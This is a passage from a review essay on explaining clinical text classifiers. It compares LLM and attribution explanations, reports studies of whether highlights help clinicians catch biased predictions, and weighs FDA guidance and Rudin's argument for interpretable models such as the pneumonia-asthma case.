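Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) directly compared a language model with attribution methods in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, but they had it explain another model's predictions rather than its own. They had trained that other model, a relative of BERT called BioLinkBERT, to classify published clinical studies by whether they were methodologically rigorous. They chose 200 studies spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so many of the predictions were uncertain.

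GPT-4o could mask any tokens and see how BioLinkBERT's output changed. It first masked each token individually, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally gave every token a score. One version of the prompt gave only the tokens' positions, and the other also included the words and the criteria for rigour. Faithfulness is measured with a deletion test. The test masks the tokens scored as evidence for rigour, separately masks those scored as evidence against it, and averages the resulting changes in probability.

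| Method | Faithfulness | Tokens scored as evidence against rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.026 |
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, with the words | 0.029 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | −0.021 |

The negative values mean that masking the words GPT-4o had scored as evidence against rigour lowered BioLinkBERT's rigour ratings, when it should have raised them. GPT-4o also scored "pilot" as evidence for rigour, while SHAP and integrated gradients scored it as evidence against. Its scores barely correlated with theirs (at most 0.03, compared with 0.37 between SHAP and integrated gradients). GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per study.

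GPT-4o had enough information to rank the tokens, because it had the results of masking each one and, for every study, initially defined importance as the change in the predicted probability. An ordinary program could have produced a leave-one-out ranking by subtracting the probabilities and sorting the differences. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that GPT-4o could not combine the masking results reliably, not that it had too few of them. SHAP worked with only 86 masked copies of a 512-token text.

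The deletion test may favour SHAP, which also works by masking, but integrated gradients does not use masking and scored just as well. Zhou and colleagues tried only two prompts and used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to ask a language model to estimate attribution scores for another classifier when SHAP or integrated gradients can compute them.

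Language models have done better than attribution methods at finding evidence that people accept, as Gemini did in Li and colleagues' billing-code study, but this shows only that their evidence is more plausible. None of the studies in this section compares a model's own stated evidence with attribution scores for the same model on clinical notes, so it remains unclear which is more faithful. A hospital could run a small version of that comparison on its own notes by separately deleting the passage the model cites, the passage an attribution method ranks highest and a random passage of similar length. It would ask for the label several times after each deletion and see which deletion changes the label most often.

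## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong prediction

Hospitals show explanations to clinicians partly so that they can reject predictions made for bad reasons. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if clinicians accept those predictions anyway. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using a deliberately biased model, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Their explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, so the results apply only indirectly to highlighted text.

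The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Participants first assessed two patients without help, as a baseline. They then assessed three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

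One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted features of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that associated heart failure with being overweight and highlighted body fat. The researchers meant these explanations to look obviously wrong, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

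Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how accuracy changed from there, in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

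The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would be well short of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model.

Each clinician made three judgements per patient, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra wrong judgement for every three patients. Most of this loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

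Half of the study's predictions came from biased models, presumably a far larger share than in most hospitals. If the average effects held elsewhere, a tool with heat maps would do more harm than good once about a third of its predictions were this biased (4.4 ÷ 13.5). But a bias about age would harm mainly older patients, and a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could miss that harm.

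The study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. Clinicians may take more care with real patients, though they also have less time. The result is still worrying because the heat maps seem to have been broadly faithful. The researchers had trained the model to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, and the heat maps highlighted signs of age. Many clinicians followed the model's predictions even though the heat maps showed which parts of the image the model relied on.

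Other studies of medical images have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%, though 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain over predictions alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

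### What carries over from X-rays to notes

To object to the biased pneumonia model, a clinician had to notice that the heat map covered bones, work out that bones reveal age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of infection. A clinician who saw "82-year-old" highlighted in a note could skip the first two steps because the highlight directly shows which feature the model used.

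But clinicians would also have less reason to object to a highlighted "82-year-old" than to highlighted collarbones, because older patients do get pneumonia more often. Finding out which effect is stronger would take a similar trial with a biased note classifier.

A highlight on the patient's age would be faithful both to a model that treats age as a minor risk factor and to one that predicts pneumonia for every patient over 80. The highlight shows which words the model used but not how it used them. A readable model would show its rule for age directly, although people can overlook errors there too.

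A faithful highlight also leaves out words that did not affect the prediction. Suppose the note mentions a swollen calf and a recent long flight, which suggest a blood clot in the lungs, and the model was never trained to detect clots. Those words stay uncoloured, but they are the ones the clinician most needs to notice.

*CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in a medical record that a machine-written summary has left out. Three clinicians tested it, and the share of omissions found was higher with the tool for all three. Part of this gain was automatic, because an omission counted as found if either the clinician or the tool marked it, but all three clinicians also marked more omissions themselves. The clinicians co-wrote the paper, so this evidence is only preliminary.

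### Highlights and acceptance of wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran a larger test on text, using crowd workers instead of clinicians. Each worker judged whether 50 reviews, of either beer or books, were positive or negative. The workers saw a transformer classifier's recommended answer and its confidence, and some also saw highlights on the words that LIME scored as most influential. About 100 participants saw each version of the display.

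The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right on 84% of them, close to people's accuracy when working alone. They did this because the AI in earlier studies had usually been much more accurate than the people, who could improve just by accepting more of its answers. That improvement did not show that explanations helped people find the AI's mistakes.

People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. Adding highlights made no significant difference on beer or book reviews, and neither did adding written explanations on questions from a law-school admission test.

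For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People had become more willing to accept its answer in both cases. With only two possible answers, as in the review tasks, overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

where $a$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $r$ is the share of right ones that people accept, and $w$ is the share of wrong ones that they accept. With $a = 0.84$, an explanation that raised both $r$ and $w$ by five points would raise accuracy by 3.4 points, even though people had become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An average gain, such as the one in the melanoma study, is therefore not enough to show that explanations help people catch errors.

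The exception was book reviews, where highlights improved accuracy by 5% over showing confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing obvious errors. Participants were also told after every review whether they had been right, while a clinician may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or may never learn.

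In a pilot study, highlighting words that supported the opposite answer as well seemed to reduce over-reliance on the classifier. The researchers then built a version that showed this opposing evidence only when the classifier was less confident. With this version, people agreed less often with the classifier's uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by one of the researchers did not significantly improve accuracy either. Yet in the beer task, 70% of participants who saw these phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. So even highlights that make sense to readers may not help them make better decisions.

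### How readers interpret the colours

Readers may also misjudge what a highlight shows. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this with 50 crowd workers in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Each worker saw 150 sentences from reviews, with every word shaded by its supposed importance to a model. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers assigned the shades at random so they could separate the effect of colour from that of other features.

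Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were lower for words in longer sentences and higher for emotionally strong words. Participants partly based their ratings on what would have mattered to them. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would be important.

Schuff and colleagues confirmed the effect of word length in a German study and in a third study that used real integrated-gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect on Wikipedia texts with SHAP scores and found that neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems.

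None of these studies used clinical notes, but the problem could be serious there. A reader might underrate the word "no" because it is short and looks unimportant, even when it had the most influence on the model's prediction. A reader might also dismiss a highlighted underscore that reveals a shortcut the model uses.

Participants also judged each colour relative to the others in the same sentence. A darkly shaded word can therefore look important even if no word had much effect on the output, particularly in software that rescales the colours for each note.

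Bar charts removed the effect of word length, but the medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' small study of attention found them less helpful than shaded backgrounds for one type of article. A hospital that chose a display based on its clinicians' preferences might therefore choose the more misleading one.

### What clinicians prefer

In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 clinicians about four kinds of explanation. Nurses and nurse practitioners made up 78% of the group, and only three were physicians. The clinicians looked at a transformer's predictions of whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, which were based on admission notes in MIMIC-III. The explanations were LIME highlights, attention highlights, notes from similar patients with the predicted outcome, and reasons written by GPT-4.

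Fifteen participants ranked the written reasons first, and 12 ranked LIME first. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 participants complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Highlighted words such as "of" and "with" particularly bothered some of them. Fourteen participants said the words LIME highlighted matched their own thinking.

All of these are judgements of plausibility. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome and had to give three reasons for the outcome and three against it. It had no information about how the classifier had reached its prediction, so its explanation, the most popular one, could be faithful only by coincidence. A clinician might still find its reasons against the prediction useful.

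Eighteen participants agreed that the written reasons increased their confidence. Greater confidence helps only when the prediction deserves it, and the survey did not test whether the predictions did. Hou and Wang had also checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obviously wrong or irrelevant information. Participants therefore had little chance to show whether they could spot a bad explanation, and they made no clinical decisions.

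### Faster review with evidence attached

Clinical staff have had better results when they use AI to find facts in notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. For each note, it reports the side effects described, their severity, whether the doctor attributed them to the treatment, and the supporting evidence. In a randomised crossover study, 17 clinical trial staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without.

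With help, the median time per note fell 43.5%, from 428 to 242 seconds. The odds that all of a reviewer's labels were correct were 1.45 times as high with help as without it, although the interval of 1.01 to 2.08 only just excludes no effect. In a separate comparison, participants' accuracy in grading severity did not differ significantly.

Agreement between reviewers rose much more, from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gallifant and colleagues count this as an improvement, and consistent records are valuable in a clinical trial. But reviewers also agree when they all accept the same wrong suggestion, which could partly explain why agreement rose so much while the gain in accuracy was uncertain. The study also tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the evidence contributed beyond the suggested labels.

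Machine-written summaries may not save time either. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart-failure history, with or without a summary. They took 9.45 minutes on average with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers put too much weight on trust, reliance and accuracy at the AI's own task. These measures can miss both how clinicians use AI successfully and how it fails to help them. A highlight that helps a nurse find the right paragraph is useful even if it does not change the final diagnosis. This is a fair criticism of judging highlights only by diagnostic accuracy, but a hospital that relies on clinicians to reject wrong predictions still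 needs to know whether they do.

### When the evidence appears to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured physicians' responses to right and wrong advice separately. Forty-six dermatology physicians first answered medical questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

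The table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

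When a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call this a key safety risk. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign citations, so physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to judge that a source supported it. No group saw the answer without sources, so the study cannot show that the sources caused the switches.

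Trusting an answer with apparent support was also sensible on average. In the first column, the model was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Physicians ended up with the right answer in 101 of the 144, so they would have done better by always switching to the model's answer. But even with the sources, they couldn't identify the model's 23 wrong answers.

If highlighted evidence in clinical notes usually accompanies correct predictions, clinicians will reasonably learn to trust it, and they will miss the rare wrong prediction that comes with convincing evidence. Highlights that are better on average could make those errors even harder to catch.

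Another approach is to withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test with clinicians choosing treatments for acute respiratory failure. When they saw inaccurate predictions, 55% of their treatment decisions were correct, compared with 62% when the software withheld those predictions. The difference was not statistically significant, and withholding predictions increased false negatives. Withholding also helps little when a model is confident in its errors, as a systematically biased model may be.

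### The FDA's condition of independent review

Regulation gives software makers another reason to offer highlights. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

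The FDA regulates clinical decision support software as a device unless it meets four criteria (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Under the fourth, the software must be intended to enable the health care professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

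According to the training provider CITI Program, the first criterion makes it difficult for software that analyses medical images, such as the X-ray models in Jabbour and colleagues' study, to qualify. Software that analyses notes is more likely to qualify, so the fourth criterion matters more for it.

The FDA recommends satisfying that criterion by stating the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. It also recommends explaining in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review adds that the software should provide relevant information about the patient and other known and unknown factors, so that professionals can apply their own judgement.

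A highlight alone does not seem to give clinicians enough information to tell whether a prediction is wrong. It can point to relevant facts about the patient, but it doesn't show whether the developer tested the model on similar patients or whether important information is missing from the record.

Whether highlighted text helps meet the criterion depends on the recommendation. A clinician can read the highlighted passage to check a diagnosis that a doctor has already recorded, as with billing codes, but no passage can confirm a predicted risk of death. A clinician who started palliative care because of such a prediction would be relying on the software in the way the criterion is meant to prevent.

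The criterion also refers to what the software is intended to enable, so it may allow features that appear to support independent review but don't help clinicians catch errors. Before release, a developer could test whether highlights help by planting known errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and measuring how often clinicians reject them with and without the highlights.

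## The pneumonia risk model and the argument for interpretable models

Developers can only plant errors that somebody has already thought of. Because one of their models was readable, researchers in the 1990s found a dangerous error that nobody had planted. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which used patient data to estimate who was likely to die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

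One of the project's methods produced if-then rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

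Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total to a probability. AUC here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have fixed that by, for example, retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk without anyone noticing. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

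### One curve for each factor

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model, the sum of curves that Enouen and Liu linked to SHAP. The data were tabular, with no free text. They described each of 14,199 patients by 46 factors, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model is

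$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one factor, with a shape learned from the data. Each $f_{ij}$ is a term for a pair of factors and can be read as a coloured grid. The software fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that account for variation the curves don't explain. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which together with the 46 single curves gives the model 56 terms.

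A reader can add up a patient's risk score by hand. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term is zero, the total is about −0.85, or a 30% risk.

Caruana and colleagues also tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 factors and about 200,000 training patients. The table gives the AUC on new patients. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are too complicated to read.

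| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the best or nearly tied for best on both tasks. The table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues mention that they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset. That would put them roughly level with the additive model.

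The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, and its asthma term visibly lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. Caruana and colleagues also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspect the same cause. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored every normal rate as zero.

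Anyone who can see the asthma term still needs medical judgement to decide what its value should be, because few asthmatic patients in the data can have received ordinary care. The corrected model would probably also score slightly worse on the test patients, since those with asthma had received intensive care too. Caruana and colleagues warn that dropping a factor and retraining the model changes the other curves, because the model then relies more on correlated factors. A model retrained without the asthma factor might learn much the same pattern from wheezing, which is also among the 46 factors.

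If a neural network had learned this pattern from admission notes instead, a highlight on "asthma" would look sensible, because clinicians expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. With an unsigned method, such as attention or the length of the gradient, the highlight would not show that the word had lowered the predicted risk. A signed highlight could reveal the error, but only to someone who opened an asthmatic patient's note and checked the colour.

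### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build readable models for medicine and criminal justice instead of attaching explanations to unreadable ones.

She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust it.

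This argument is sound for explanations in Rudin's sense, where a second model imitates the first, like the linear models that Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained to copy a billing-code network. It is weaker against a leave-one-out score, which does not imitate anything and misleads only readers who take it to mean more than it does. An imitation that is wrong on some inputs may still be right on all the inputs a hospital cares about, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is rather than whether it is faithful.

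Her stronger point is that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model could have reproduced the scores well while misrepresenting how COMPAS produced them.

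Rudin also argues that a saliency map (a highlight on an image) shows which parts of the image a network uses but not how it uses them. She prints two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Text highlights can be somewhat more informative, because a word is more specific than a patch of fur and signed scores that compare two labels can show which label the word favours. But they still don't show what rule the classifier applies to the word, as with the highlighted "82-year-old" in the previous section.

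An interpretable model also lets users see which facts it leaves out, so they can adjust for them. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to do that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. A clinician who reads the list of 46 pneumonia factors can see that smoking is not among them and adjust the estimate. With a neural network that processes whole notes, the clinician cannot easily tell which facts have already affected the estimate.

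Her claim about typing errors is less relevant. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. This is a reason to prefer models with few inputs. A readable model with thousands of inputs would be even more prone to typing errors, unless software filled them in.

Rudin concedes that post-hoc explanations can help with debugging. She describes a network meant to detect disease on chest X-rays that instead picked up on the word "portable", which marks the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. An unreliable explanation can still be useful to a developer, who can check a suspicious highlight by editing the input and running the model again. Ribeiro and colleagues' discovery of "Posting" is an example.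 However, Adebayo and colleagues found that such explanations often fail to reveal shortcuts that nobody already suspects.

### SHAP against a model with known weights

A readable model can also be used to check explanation methods, because its weights show which factors it relies on. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (Chang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) does this with a regression trained on about 1.2 million hospital stays of patients insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people. The regression predicted unplanned readmission or death from billing records converted into 3,143 yes-or-no factors. The paper compares the factors that SHAP ranked highest for this model with those that had the largest weights in the regression.

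The two lists disagreed. The largest weights for the first week after discharge included those for a stay of less than a day, which multiplied the risk by about 2.6, and for leaving hospital against medical advice. SHAP's top four factors were all types of treatment or diagnosis from the patient's recent history. Chang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to correlations between factors and conclude that SHAP did not come close to the truth.

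This conclusion goes too far, because weights and SHAP scores measure different things. In a simple linear model with independent factors, the SHAP score of a factor is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose that a yes-or-no factor with weight $\beta$ applies to a share $q$ of patients. The average size of its score is then

$$2\,|\beta|\,q\,(1-q)$$

A factor with a weight of 1 that applies to 1% of patients averages 0.02, while a factor with a weight of 0.1 that applies to half of them averages 0.05. SHAP would rank the second factor higher, which is correct by SHAP's definition. Leaving against medical advice is presumably rare, so it could have a large weight and a low SHAP ranking even if the software worked correctly.

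The study also compares SHAP scores for a 30-day prediction with weights for one week, though Chang and colleagues report that the weights for later weeks did not match either. A fairer test would use the known weights to calculate what the exact SHAP scores should be. The study is still a useful warning, because many readers would assume that a SHAP ranking lists the factors that change a patient's risk most, and in this case it did not.

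### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin's most important claim for a hospital is that it can use an interpretable model without giving up accuracy. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with individually meaningful factors. She reports that complicated and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data after proper preparation. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She also presents a three-rule model, based on age, sex and past offences, that is about as accurate as COMPAS.

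She offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ the most accurate model anyone can find. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good:

$$\{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

Because data are finite, many different models may fit them almost equally well. Rudin argues that the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. She presents this as a hypothesis rather than a proof. A large set could still consist entirely of neural networks that differ in uninteresting ways.

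The Medicare study supports her on tabular data, because preparing the data mattered far more than the choice of model. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.666 with raw counts, such as the number of hospital visits, and 0.747 after Chang and colleagues turned the counts into thresholds ("at least two visits"). Their own regression and a neural network both scored 0.750, and XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, scored 0.741.

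The argument for interpretable models is harder to apply to free text. In an appendix, Rudin singles out images and speech as fields where the choice of method affects performance, because the data are raw pixels or sound. She doesn't say where text belongs. Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claiming that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate, interpretable model. But words fall somewhere between pixels and laboratory results, because some, such as "diabetes", are meaningful alone and others, such as "no", mean little without the words around them.

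An additive model with pairs can handle the invented note "denies pain", because the earlier formula, $0.10 + 0.80p - 0.70pd$, is a sum of single and paired terms. But while 46 factors form 1,035 pairs, a vocabulary of 10,000 words forms nearly 50 million. A pair term that records only whether both words occur would also treat "denies fever, reports pain" as a denial of pain.

The evidence in earlier sections also counts against Rudin's claim for text that a model reads word by word. Wood-Doughty and colleagues' linear models were much less accurate on billing codes than the network, although they were trained to copy the network rather than to predict the codes. Enouen and Liu describe a very large gap on language tasks. Rudin's grid data included free-text repair tickets, but her most accurate models used meaningful features that her team had constructed. Her claim may therefore still hold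 for clinical notes if someone first converts them into named findings such as "pain: denied".

An interpretable model can also be too long to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has 4,456 terms. They point out that often fewer than 100 are relevant to any one patient, and they explain individual predictions with the top six. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the leading terms were numbers of previous hospital stays. But finding another problem like the asthma one would require inspecting every term, which would take about 74 hours at one minute each. Rudin herself suggests that people can handle about seven items at once.

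She proposes that regulators forbid unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. This milder rule seems sensible for clinical text, where nobody can assume in advance whether a readable model will perform as well, and a hospital could demand the report from a vendor without waiting for a law. But building a good readable model takes skill and time, and a vendor would have little reason to try hard.

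### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share many of Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations of individual predictions. But they recommend rigorous internal and external validation (tests on new patients from the same source and from elsewhere) rather than the interpretable models she calls for, and they advise against making explainability a condition of clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* similarly warns that requiring explanations for black-box systems would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones.

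The asthma case shows a weakness in relying on validation. The error would have improved the model's score in internal validation, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. The same would have happened in external validation at any hospital that treated asthmatic patients this way. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have revealed the problem, but patients might have died. In a 2017 talk, Caruana imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

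Reading a model cannot show how well it will work on another hospital's patients, and an expert will notice only patterns that look wrong. The pneumonia model's risk curve jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the jumps reflected retirement, changes in insurance, different treatment of the very old or chance. A hospital with a readable model would therefore still need the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

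The asthma error arose because the data recorded outcomes under existing care, while the hospital needed to predict outcomes under different care. Chang and colleagues tried to correct for a similar problem. Doctors decide where to discharge patients partly by how ill they are, which distorts comparisons between destinations such as nursing facilities and home. The researchers therefore also modelled the discharge decision and used the predicted probabilities to adjust the estimated effects. This adjustment works only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors' decisions.

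### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some philosophers think that the demand for explanation holds AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, discusses an older ideal that expert systems should justify their advice by the causes of disease and the principles of treatment. Doctors often can't do this. They prescribe some drugs without knowing how the drugs work, and London writes that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine. He therefore gives priority to accuracy supported by empirical evidence. McCoy and colleagues made a similar case in 2022.

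This is a good argument against demanding a medical theory behind every prediction, but Rudin asks only for an explanation of how the model works, which she distinguishes from an explanation of how the world works. The additive pneumonia model offers no theory of why patients die, but its calculation is visible, and that was enough to expose the asthma error.

The comparison with drugs also implies that high accuracy on old records is not enough to justify trusting software. Doctors can reasonably trust a drug with an unknown mechanism if trials have shown that patients who take it do better. A classifier's good AUC does not show that using it helps patients, since the model that favoured sending asthmatic patients home had a good AUC too. London's reasoning would support using an unreadable classifier if it had improved patients' outcomes in a trial.

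Accuracy may not be enough when a model helps decide who receives scarce care. *“Just” accuracy?* finds London's argument partly compelling but holds that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explainability. A patient who loses a place in intensive care may have a claim to know why, even if the model is usually right. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A highlighted discharge summary is written for clinicians and would tell most patients very little.

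### Readers who overlook a visible error

A readable model helps only if people notice what is wrong with it. *To explain or not to explain?*, a discussion of clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explainability can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others used the same model without seeing the calculation. Those who saw the calculation were worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that these participants had too much information to take in.

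The result suggests that transparency does not automatically protect users, which is consistent with the trial in which heat maps did not protect clinicians from the errors of biased X-ray models. But the participants in the experiments were judging one prediction after another. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule by inspecting a model before anyone used it, and they had the time and medical knowledge to recognize that the rule was surprising. The experiments are therefore a stronger argument against showing the full calculation beside every prediction than against having experts check a readable model in advance, which a hospital could do without showing the calculation to users.

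### How little either remedy is used

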